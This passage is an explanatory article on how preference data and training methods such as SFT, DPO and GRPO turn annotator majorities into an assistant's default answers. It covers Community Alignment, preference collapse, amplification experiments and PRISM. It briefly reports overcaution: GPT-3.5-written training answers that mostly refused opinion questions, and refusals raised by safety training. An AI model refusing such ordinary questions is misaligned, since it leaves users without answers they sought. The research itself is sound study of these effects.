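Developers usually generate candidate answers by sampling from a model several times independently. Temperature controls how random each choice of token is. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, and at one it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Raising the temperature changed the wording of the answers but did not reliably make the values they expressed more varied. Averaged across models, a set of four answers sampled at a temperature of one included at least one traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30 per cent of the time.

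Drawing more samples is an inefficient remedy. If each answer has a probability p of being traditional, the chance that at least one of four is traditional is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which equals 15 per cent when p is about 4 per cent. Reaching a 60 per cent chance would take 23 answers, which is more than an annotator would read, and the number would be higher if the probability varied between prompts.

Zhang and colleagues reached 60 per cent with four responses. They used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They told a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". Because the model writes all four in one reply, it can take account of the earlier ones when writing the later ones. Coverage of survival-oriented answers rose from 30 to 53 per cent, although the instruction did not name any particular values.

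One of the prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four independent replies from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off. When GPT-4o wrote four replies together, one treated procrastination as a sign that the person needed a break, another offered to plan the task, another proposed starting for just five minutes, and the last defended slowing down. With this second set, an annotator who values hard work and one who values rest could make different choices.

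To test whether this variety helps a model learn, the team took more than 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers. One set came from independent samples of Llama 3.3 70B, another from the 21 models in the original PRISM data, and the third from Llama writing four different answers together. A GPT-4o judge chose the answer in each set that best expressed a given value. The team then tuned two Llama models on those choices in several ways, and the same judge compared their answers with those of the untuned models. A win rate of 50 per cent means no change. The win rates below are for the larger model, tuned on the chosen answers and then with DPO.

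| Value the judge favoured | Llama, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | Llama, four answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Secular | 51% | 52% | 64% |

Asking one model to write four different answers together helped a lot, but using 21 models instead of one barely helped. The answers written together beat the 21-model set in 31 of 32 comparisons across values, methods and model sizes. The exception was the smaller model steered towards survival values with ten examples in its prompt. The gains were smallest for secular values, probably because the untuned models already expressed them.

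Because the judge supplies the labels, this tests whether training can pick up a preference that the data express consistently. Real annotators are less consistent and do not each hold a single value. Using one judge for both labelling and scoring is reasonable here, since the comparison is between sets of candidates, but it cannot show that people would like the tuned models better. Zhang and colleagues consider the evidence for their sampling method weaker than the evidence that ordinary sampling fails, because they tested only these two axes. The answers can also seem artificial. A smaller Llama model, given ten of the chosen answers as examples, described itself "as a critical thinker" in a reply about organic food.

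The variety still comes from a model, so it is limited to alternatives the model can write and treats as different. The family-centred answer that the annotator wanted might appear as a caricature of tradition, and she might reject it because it is clumsy. Before the main survey, the team ran a small study with about 200 people per country in which participants could describe their own answer if none of those offered suited them. This can reveal an option that no model produced, though it takes more of each person's time.

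The team used joint sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About 66 per cent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four answers in each turn. In the first turn, three were deliberately different and one was a default, and in later turns all four were deliberately different. The instructions told annotators to use only their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, which avoids the confusion over standards in earlier projects. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinion divides on the same prompt.

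Community Alignment also restricts its shared prompts, which the team had Llama write with instructions to avoid subjects including physical and mental health, politics and human rights. Health was one of the most common topics among the Indian and Brazilian users in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, but in Community Alignment, feedback on health depends on annotators raising it in their own prompts.

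## How does a majority in the training data become the model's default?

At least ten people judged each shared prompt in Community Alignment, so developers can see whether opinion split nine to one or six to four. Standard training discards that information. The reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, and preference optimisation then raises the probability of the highest-scoring answers, so the model can end up almost always giving an answer that only a moderate majority preferred.

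### One reward for two groups

Suppose that annotators compare two replies to the eldest child. Answer 1 recommends taking the job and answer 2 recommends staying. Seventy per cent of the annotators belong to a group that chooses answer 1 nine times in ten, and the other 30 per cent belong to a group that chooses it one time in ten. Developers seldom include who made each choice in the reward model's training data, so the model learns from the pooled choices. Answer 1 wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent of the pooled comparisons.

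Most developers fit the reward model on the assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, that people choose answer 1 with probability

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If answer 1 won a share s of the comparisons, the best fit makes the predicted probability equal to s, which gives

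$$r_1-r_2=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here the reward gap is ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. A reward model fitted to the larger group alone would have a gap of ln 9, or 2.2, and one fitted to the smaller group would have a gap of −2.2, so the pooled reward describes neither group. The pooled gap would be the same if every annotator were undecided and chose answer 1 with a probability of 66 per cent, so it can't be used to tell a divided population from a hesitant one.

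Substituting this gap into the formula for the tuned model gives the odds of answer 1 after tuning:

$$\frac{\pi_r(1)}{\pi_r(2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(1)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(2)}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{\beta}$$

If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, a β of 1 raises answer 1 to 66 per cent of responses, the same as its share of the votes. A β of 3 raises it to 88 per cent and a β of 5 to 96.5 per cent. The annotators are the same in all three cases, and only the weight developers give the scores changes.

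Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect. For a single choice between two answers, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A model that gives answer 1 with probability 0.66 at a temperature of one would give it 96.5 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.2. Developers could match the annotators' split in training and still lose it by deploying the model at a low temperature.

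This concentration increases the overall share of replies that match what the user would have chosen, but reduces it for the smaller group. At β = 1, 63 per cent of replies match for users from the larger group and 37 per cent for users from the smaller one. At β = 5, the figures are 87 and 13 per cent, and the average over all users rises from 55 to 65 per cent. An assistant that must reply without learning anything about the user therefore does better on average by following the majority, as Park and colleagues also showed with a two-cluster model.

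### Which answer wins when there are more than two?

When annotators' comparisons of two answers are pooled, the favourite is the answer that wins most of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens with more than two answers. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following, or the day of the week, if it affects the choice.

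They proved that a single reward fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. The Borda count of an answer a is

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b)$$

where 𝒜 is the set of answers and p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b (an answer compared with itself counts as one half). The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and annotators who see every pair equally often.

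The Borda count and majority rule can favour different answers. Suppose the eldest child could get one of three answers: take the job, stay, or talk it through with the family first. If 60 per cent of annotators rank them job, talk, stay, and 40 per cent rank them talk, stay, job, "take the job" beats each other answer with 60 per cent of the votes. But everyone prefers talking to staying, so "talk" has the highest Borda count, at 0.63 against 0.57 for the job and 0.30 for staying. Fitting rewards to these comparisons puts "talk" about 0.3 points above "take the job". With β at 5 and a starting model that gives all three equally often, the tuned model says "talk" 82 per cent of the time.

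If "stay" had not been a candidate answer, "take the job" would have won with 60 per cent, and tuning with the same β would have raised its share to 88 per cent. No annotator ranked staying first, yet whether annotators see it as an option decides which advice the assistant gives. Omitting an answer can therefore also change how strongly the assistant favours the remaining ones.

Annotators can also benefit from lying under this rule. If the 60 per cent who want the job claimed to prefer staying to talking, the Borda count of "talk" would fall to 0.43 and the job would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues used existing results about voting to show that annotators can have an incentive to misreport in this way. Freelancers paid per comparison have little reason to do this, but an organised group that gives feedback on a deployed chatbot might.

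Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. Tuning the assistant on users' feedback removes this information, which helps the majority slightly and harms poorer students a great deal. Suppose 80 per cent of students are wealthier and lose 1 unit of usefulness each from seeing the information, and the rest gain 10. Showing it to everyone is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per student on average, but 80 per cent of comparisons would favour leaving it out.

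One proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. In a test on Anthropic's feedback data, where some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, the model detected the conflict between the two standards without labels showing which standard each comparison followed. Developers can use such a model to find where people's judgements diverge, but they still have to decide what the assistant should do there.

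### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examined how a model is trained with a finished reward model. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer, an accurate reward model scores it slightly higher, and training that only maximises the reward will then produce that answer every time. They call it preference collapse when a tuned model virtually disregards the minority's preference.

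The penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents total collapse, but it also introduces a bias. In the odds formula, the tuned model reproduces the annotators' split only if β is 1 and the starting model favours neither answer. If the starting model recommended the job 80 per cent of the time, the 66 per cent vote would raise that to 89 per cent even at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

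The severity of the collapse depends on β and on how close the vote was. The paper illustrates the general problem with a hypothetical example in which people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30 but a model expresses a preference of 90 to 10. If the model started at 50 to 50, that result corresponds to a β of about 2.6, while turning a 51 per cent majority into 90 per cent would take a β of about 55.

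Developers often choose a fairly high β. For their experiments on value drift, Bhatia and colleagues followed common practice and set the penalty to 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. Their penalty is the inverse of the β used here, so these settings correspond to β values of 20 and 10. At a β of 10, the 66 per cent vote would become 99.9 per cent. This is the theoretical target, and training usually stops well before reaching it. For PPO, the target also depends on the scale of the rewards.

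Stopping early limits the bias without removing it, so Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty for departing from the starting model with a bonus for entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the answers. Maximising the average reward plus the entropy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. This is the share of people who would choose that answer according to the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. The change removes the starting model's influence, but that model also keeps the text fluent, so in practice they applied the rule only to answers that resemble natural language.

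In tests on two small models, the method reduced the distance between the tuned model's distribution and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so a large part of the mismatch remained. Even a perfect match would preserve only the pooled split. In the eldest child's case, every user would have a 66 per cent chance of hearing "take the job", whichever group they came from.

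### Does instruction tuning settle the matter first?

These results take the starting model as given, but that model has usually already been through instruction tuning, and Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage does most to set a model's stances. They assembled 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, the death penalty and family values, from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for PRISM. Four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, answered the questions at intervals during training. GPT-4o labelled the stances in their answers, and two of the researchers checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 92 per cent of them.

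The earlier comparison of WildChat and Alpaca on immigration comes from this study. The researchers also classified the training data related to the test questions, and found that 72 per cent of the WildChat conversations were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. In both cases the models moved towards the majority stance in their data. After 9 per cent of the training steps on WildChat, a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration was already close to its peak.

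In a sample of 500 WildChat conversations labelled "neutral", 62 per cent were refusals and only 38 per cent were balanced discussions. The researchers attribute the high share of refusals to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers and tended to avoid taking sides. A model trained on these answers learns to avoid such questions, although the people who asked them presumably wanted an answer.

#### Preference data with little to say about values

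The researchers then applied preference optimisation to the tuned models, using two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They describe the effect as minimal or absent. This is fair for some topics but less so for others, such as climate change, where one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27 and another by 0.20. Those shifts are smaller than the 0.38 that WildChat caused on immigration, but large enough for users to notice.

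They argue that the effect is small because the two answers in a pair usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. A preference between them therefore carries almost no information about values, which is also why the weight on family-centredness dropped out of the simple reward model. Because the scores barely differ between stances, the trained model keeps the stances of the starting model.

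In one test, Qwen2.5-72B wrote a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The supportive answer was always labelled as preferred in one version of the data, and the opposed answer in the other. Preference optimisation on this data could change a model's stances considerably. On immigration, DPO raised the small Llama model's probability of support by 0.53 when the data favoured support, and its probability of opposition by 0.46 when the data favoured opposition. PPO changed the same probabilities by less than 0.1.

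Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances the model already holds and only partly moves it towards unlikely ones. Their figures only partly support this. On the death penalty, DPO raised opposition by 0.81 but support by only 0.30, which fits their conclusion. On abortion, however, it moved a mostly neutral model almost as far towards support (0.84) as towards opposition (0.90).

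The contrast between DPO and PPO is also uncertain, because the researchers trained DPO at a learning rate 20 times the one they used for PPO, so DPO took larger steps. They attribute PPO's smaller shifts to its penalty, and found that weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts, as the formula predicts. But for DPO, they found that a heavier penalty setting allowed larger shifts. One possible reason is that this setting also scales each of DPO's updates, and the size of the updates matters more than the eventual target if the run ends early.

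### Mixing two groups' answers

In Bhatia's study, the share of each stance in the instruction data depended on what the collections happened to contain. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled these shares. They used OpinionQA questions on which the majorities of two groups gave answers on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. Each pair had between 104 and 200 such questions.

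For each pair of groups, they trained on half of the questions and held out the other half. With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, they reworded each training question in 25 ways and paired each rewording with one group's majority answer or the other's. They built 11 versions of each training set, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. Then they trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families.

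All the models went through instruction tuning first. Some stopped there, and others went on to DPO, GRPO, or both in either order, which makes five training paths. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and is trained to make those with above-average rewards more probable. The researchers varied the mix only in the last stage of each path and kept the data balanced in earlier stages, except when they were testing how models unlearn a lean.

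They measured the result with an agreement score. If p is the first group's share of the training answers, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of test questions on which the model's top answer matches the first and the second group's majority, then

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

The amplification score measures how far agreement overshoots the mix. It equals Agr(p) − p when p is above one half and p − Agr(p) when p is below, so a score of zero means the model reproduced the mix. Suppose Democrats supply 70 per cent of the answers, and the model matches the Democratic majority on 85 questions, the Republican majority on 10 and neither on 5. Its agreement score is 85/95, or 0.89, and its amplification score is 0.89 − 0.70 = 0.19, or 19 points.

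The table shows the average amplification in points over the three models and three pairs of groups, calculated from the results in the paper. The highest possible average is 25 points, because a 90 to 10 mix can be amplified by at most 10. The last column shows how certain the models were about individual questions when the data were evenly split, from 0 (probability spread equally over the options) to 1 (all probability on one option).

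| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered | Certainty with evenly split data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (SFT) | +15.4 | −5.0 | below 0.25 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 | over 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 | nearly 0.8 |

On questions covered in training, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training path amplified the imbalance. The exception was Qwen with the education groups, trained with GRPO and then DPO. The training path made more difference than the model or the pair of groups.

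#### How much of this is amplification?

The score for instruction tuning may overstate what happens inside the model. Instruction tuning rewards a model for matching frequencies, so if 70 per cent of the examples for a question give one answer, the ideal model gives that answer a probability of 0.7. But the agreement score is based only on the model's top answer, which will be the same every time. If the two groups' answers are scattered at random over the 25 rewordings, a model that matched the frequencies perfectly would show an average amplification of about 21 points, more than any of the models showed. The models' low certainty after instruction tuning also suggests that their probabilities kept much of the division between the answers.

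Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full distributions and still found amplification, but less of it, especially for instruction tuning. This check is weaker than it looks because it measures which group's survey responses the model is closer to, and on many questions the two groups' responses were similar despite their different majorities. Suppose 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other say yes. A model that copied a 70 to 30 training mix without amplifying it would put 0.7 on yes, which is higher than either group's share, and would get the maximum agreement score with the first group.

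DPO is a clearer case of collapse. Models that ended with DPO were fairly certain of one answer to each question, even when the data were evenly split. The path that ended with DPO and then GRPO had the lowest amplification, because its answers across all the questions divided between the groups roughly as the data did. But it was almost certain of one side on any single question, so the two measures have to be read together. A user who asks only one of the 100 questions gets a one-sided answer, even if the answers roughly match the data overall.

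Whichever of these explanations is right, a 70 per cent majority in the examples becomes the default for a user who gets the top answer. The remedy does depend on the explanation. Developers can recover the split in the examples by sampling differently if it is still there in the probabilities, but otherwise they have to change the training.

#### Questions outside the training set

Training can shift a model's answers to questions it did not cover even when the model's score in the table is negative. If 90 per cent of the training answers come from Democrats and the model then gives the Democrats' answer to 70 per cent of the unseen questions, its amplification is −20 points, but it has still acquired a Democratic lean. The models' answers to unseen questions shifted with the first group's share of the training answers when that share was between 30 and 70 per cent, and levelled off outside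 that range. The lean on unseen questions was weakest for the education groups, where amplification averaged from −9 to −22 points depending on the model and path.

This matters for requests like the eldest child's, which tuning data seldom cover. Training on opinions about other subjects can change the model's answer, though by less than training on the same subject would. However, the unseen questions came from the same polls as the training questions, and a letter about ageing parents resembles the training data much less than another poll question does.

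#### Models that reason first

The researchers also trained versions that write out their reasoning before they choose. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning in the training examples to support answers it had been given. These models' agreement scores stayed close to the mix, with little or no amplification. On unseen questions, they responded to the mix less strongly than the models that answered directly.

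Reasoning did not make them less certain of their answers, and their certainty was close to 1 for every mix. Even with an even mix, they also gave each question a firm answer, so the answers were balanced only in total. Their reasoning was also narrow, since it consisted of arguments for a conclusion someone else had fixed. It is not known whether current commercial models, which learn to reason mostly by other means, would behave the same way.

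### Can balanced data undo an earlier skew?

Liu and colleagues first used instruction tuning to give 11 copies of the Llama model different political leans. The copies' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy further with every mix.

A second round of instruction tuning on a roughly balanced set of examples removed the lean from every copy. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and those with an extreme lean needed a clear majority of answers from the opposing group to reach an even score. Combining DPO and GRPO was even less effective. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama copies and 8 of the 11 OLMo copies did not reach an even score with any mix of answers.

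The formula for the tuned model predicts most of this. When annotators split evenly, s/(1 − s) is 1, and raising it to any power leaves the starting odds unchanged, so balanced preference data don't move the model towards either answer. Instruction tuning, by contrast, moves the model towards the frequencies in the new examples, whatever it did before. With the researchers' DPO setting, which corresponds to a β of 10, 61 per cent of annotators would have to prefer the other answer to bring a model that gives one answer 99 per cent of the time to an even split.

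The learning rate may also explain part of the difference, since it was 40 times as high for instruction tuning as for DPO. Running DPO for longer or with a higher learning rate might have removed more of the lean, though on balanced data DPO's target would still have been the starting model.

Developers who discover a skew late can correct it reliably by instruction tuning on balanced examples. But in these experiments, instruction tuning also produced some of the strongest amplification, so the model would exaggerate a small imbalance left in the new examples. A separate remedy is to change how much weight different annotators' judgements get.

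#### A lean that no longer shows

Two models with the same agreement score can differ in how easily that score shifts. The researchers tried to push the trained Llama models towards the opposing group, for instance by adding an instruction to ignore the question and output the other group's answer. In models that had been balanced throughout two stages of training, 58 per cent of the answers flipped, compared with only 7 per cent in models that had first learned Republican answers and then reached a balanced score. An audit of the finished models would rate both sets as neutral.

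#### From one model to another

Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Liu and colleagues had Llama models with opposite leans answer 5,000 questions from each of three test sets, which cover commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics and weren't designed to ask for opinions. They tuned three smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on those answers, then asked them the opinion questions.

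The smaller models took on their teachers' leans in every combination of path, test set, groups and model, including on opinion questions the teachers had never seen in training. Even the teachers' answers to mathematics problems passed on some of the difference. These results make it more plausible that Chinese models acquired American values from American models' outputs, as Haslett and colleagues speculated. They also bear on Olmo 3, since other models wrote many of its training responses. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because the teachers in this experiment leaned much more strongly than a commercial model would.

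### How far do the experiments reach?

The models in Liu's and Bhatia's experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and the tuning sets were small, with 1,300 to 2,500 examples devoted to opinions. Liu and colleagues found that amplification persisted when they mixed in up to 12,500 general-knowledge questions, but opinions still made up a far larger share of the data than they would in a set as large as Olmo 3 Instruct's.

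Representing each group by its majority answer exaggerates the conflict between groups. The researchers kept only the questions on which the majorities disagreed, and treated each group's most common answer as the answer of all its members, even when many of them chose the other one. A real annotator pool would contain Democrats who gave the Republican majority's answer, so the groups would disagree less consistently and the resulting imbalance would probably be smaller.

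The models also chose from numbered options. An assistant giving advice can recommend one course, mention another and ask about a third, and a tally of top answers captures none of that. The free-form answers in Bhatia's study are closer to this kind of advice, but GPT-4o reduced each to one of three stances.

### What survives from pretraining

If instruction tuning sets a model's stances so quickly, it is unclear why reward models keep values from their base models, or why scripted Chinese news still affects answers after tuning. Some evidence does point to tuning. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Rozado in which most chat models leaned left on political quizzes while their base models were comparatively neutral, and interprets this as a sign that the lean forms during tuning.

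A neutral result from a base model is hard to interpret, however. Before tuning, the three base models in Liu's study chose the first option for at least 94.9 per cent of the questions in every set, whatever that option was, so the researchers did not treat these answers as values. A base model with strong associations could look neutral on a quiz simply because it has not learned to answer one.

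The findings are compatible if tuning replaces a model's stance on subjects its examples cover and leaves much of the rest unchanged. WildChat contains many conversations about politics, so a model trained on it quickly learns how to handle immigration. The model trained on scripted Chinese news was tuned in English, on examples that probably contained little about Chinese politics. Christian and colleagues measured reward models, whose preference data may contain little about values if the pairs resemble those Bhatia and colleagues examined. None of these studies varied the pretraining text and the coverage of the tuning examples together, and Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out, so this explanation is an inference.

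Tuning can also hide what a model learned in pretraining. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused to answer, they looked at the probabilities it assigned to the options. On 29 sensitive questions, about subjects such as gay rights and domestic violence, these hidden distributions were on average slightly closer to the survey results than the models' stated answers were. They scored 0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match. The same was true of 19 of the 23 models that had alignment training. In one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9 per cent after instruction tuning to 19 per cent after DPO and 36 per cent after reinforcement learning, while the accuracy of the answers it did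 give rose from 0.60 to 0.67.

The difference of 0.028 is small, and because the refused and answered questions differ, the refused ones may have been easier to predict. The average gap also disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the results on only 11 of the 29 questions to suppression. On another 9, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but incorrectly, and the researchers expect that only different training data would change this.

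Tuning also shifts different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base models with their tuned versions on conflicts between a person's own preference and the norms of their culture, similar to the eldest child's situation. Tuning made Llama models considerably more likely to put the person's preference first, and Qwen slightly more likely. It made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow the cultural norm.

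## Does a broader or reweighted pool of people correct the skew?

Developers who want to correct a skew have to decide what an unskewed model would do. Recruiting more varied annotators doesn't settle this. If a developer pools the annotators' choices into a single reward, training still makes the majority's answer the default, though it is now the majority of a broader pool.

### Three targets

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three things a developer might want instead.

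An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question rather than picking one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. Developers may rule out some answers on safety grounds. Such a model would give the eldest child the case for taking the job, for staying and for deciding with the family.

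A steerable model answers a request according to a specified attribute, such as a religion, a culture or a school of ethics. If the eldest child asked for advice in keeping with the family's faith, the model would give that advice rather than a secular version. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts adapting to a single user's values as steerability.

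A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population would. This is useful for piloting a survey or studying a culture, but it makes little sense for advice. An eldest child who asks whether to take a job or stay would be given one of the two answers at random.

Each target needs different data. Showing the range of views requires every view to appear in the data, so a few members of a small group might be enough. Steering to a group requires data from many of its members and a record of who they are. Matching a distribution requires the right proportions. Sorensen and colleagues add that a single model may not be able to meet all three definitions.

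They also tested whether tuning moves models away from a population's distribution of answers. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon distance from Americans' answers was 0.37 for the base version of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 0.53 for the tuned version. The distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. Part of the difference may arise because base models spread their probability more evenly, which brings them closer to almost any divided population.

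Tuned models may do better at showing a range of views, because their long answers often mention several already. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to do this deliberately, whereas an earlier system needed a set of community-specific models and another model to merge their answers. It is hard to decide which views to include, and if the range is too wide, the model gives weak views the same standing as strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but note that current models are bad at this.

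### Which population?

Any panel or set of weights needs a reference population. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population that would be for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and leave the question open.

A single country is the easiest target population to represent, because a census supplies the proportions. Xu and colleagues recommend building an annotator pool the way pollsters build a sample. The developer defines the target population, sets quotas, recruits through several channels and then weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. If people over 65 are 2 per cent of annotators and 20 per cent of adults, each of them counts ten times. Weighting amplifies the quirks of those few people along with their views, and it cannot work for a group with no members in the pool. InstructGPT's annotators included almost no one over 65.

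A world sample would give every person equal weight, but only about 40 in every thousand would be American, so Americans would have little say over how an assistant discusses American law. A separate default for each country would not solve the problem either, because most of the disagreement over everyday prompts in the Community Alignment study was between people in the same country.

An obvious choice is to weight the pool to match an assistant's users, since they are the people it serves. But the user population changes quickly, and it leaves out people who stay away because the assistant doesn't suit them. Nearly half of adults' messages to ChatGPT came from people under 26, so a sample weighted by use would include many possible eldest children and few parents who need care.

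The parents are affected by the advice even if they never open the application. No census lists the people affected by an assistant's answers, but developers can sometimes identify them. Sorensen and colleagues give the example of online communities where under-represented users are harassed more than others. A community could train its moderation software on the judgements of a jury that gives those users more seats than their share of the community.

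No single population suits every question. A panel that decides how an assistant handles a national election needs that country's citizens, while one that only provides evidence about family duties needs people who have had such duties.

### Would a matched model repeat the population's prejudices?

A model that exactly matches a population's opinions will also express that population's prejudices. If a fifth of people hold a contemptuous opinion of a minority, one reply in five will express it. Sorensen and colleagues concede this and suggest first limiting the model to a range of reasonable answers. If opinion on a question divides 50, 30 and 20 per cent and the developer excludes the last answer, the model gives the other two 62.5 and 37.5 per cent of the time.

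This works, but somebody has to decide which answers to exclude. Requiring a minimum level of popular support won't exclude a popular prejudice, so the developer has to decide, even though the sample was supposed to replace the developer's judgement. Using a narrow pool doesn't avoid the problem, because the people in it have their own prejudices and fewer of them would notice.

Developers can also have an assistant report the population's answers without adopting them. For example, it can tell an eldest child that many families would expect them to stay, without recommending that they do. This keeps the assistant from presenting contempt as advice, but developers give up the goal of making its answers match the distribution of the population's.

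People's preferences may also be bad for them. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) mention people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence of harm, and recommend that developers disclose how individuals disagreed before combining their answers.

### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

Most preference datasets contain no record of who made each choice, but Kirk and colleagues collected one that does. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a site for paid studies. The United States and United Kingdom samples were matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and 33 smaller national studies supplied most of the other participants. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Their pay came to less than £16,000 in total, before fees, so money is not the main obstacle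 to a broader pool at this scale.

Participants first described their backgrounds and values. Then each held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something that people around them disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message in 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated each answer on a slider scored from 1 to 100. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They collected 8,011 conversations. The pool of participants still leans towards White, Western and educated people.

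#### Who raises which subjects

Software sorted 70 per cent of the opening messages into 22 topics. Of the links tested between a participant's identity and a topic, 11 per cent were statistically significant, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people. Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

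The type of conversation participants had to hold was related to 21 of the 22 topics. A developer who wants more prompts about family duties would probably get them faster by asking for them than by recruiting a wider range of people. People from different backgrounds also often asked the same things. For example, one cluster of messages asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. But people's preferences differed even when their prompts were the same.

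#### Who picks which model

The ranking of the 21 models changed with the participants and the subject of conversation. Among US participants, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall rank. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations on controversial subjects and badly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the top ten models were hard to tell apart with random samples of 100 people.

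Kirk and colleagues then simulated giving a few people the power to choose a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 from the representative samples, and groups of 100 that were all male, all white or all aged 45 and over. Each group picked its favourite model, and the researchers measured how much the rest of the population liked it. The results below are for the United States.

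Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others disliked. A panel of 100 men chose a worse model for the population than a representative panel of 100 people did. A panel of 100 white participants appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred it, but its choices left non-white people worse off.

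The model with the widest appeal in the US sample was people's first choice only 45 per cent of the time when it was shown with three others. That is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance but less than a majority, so a better panel could not have found one model that most people preferred.

### Training on a panel chosen by lot

Because PRISM records who gave each rating, other researchers could train models on selected parts of it. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed sortition, which means choosing decision-makers by lottery, from citizens' assemblies. Their algorithm considers every panel that meets a set of quotas and finds a lottery over those panels that gives the person least likely to be chosen as high a chance of selection as possible.

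The quotas matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could satisfy all seven had 145 members, out of 1,394 people with usable ratings. In the hard version of the method, the researchers drew one panel and trained only on its members' choices, which meant discarding 90 per cent of the data. The soft version keeps everyone and minimises

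$$\mathcal L=\frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

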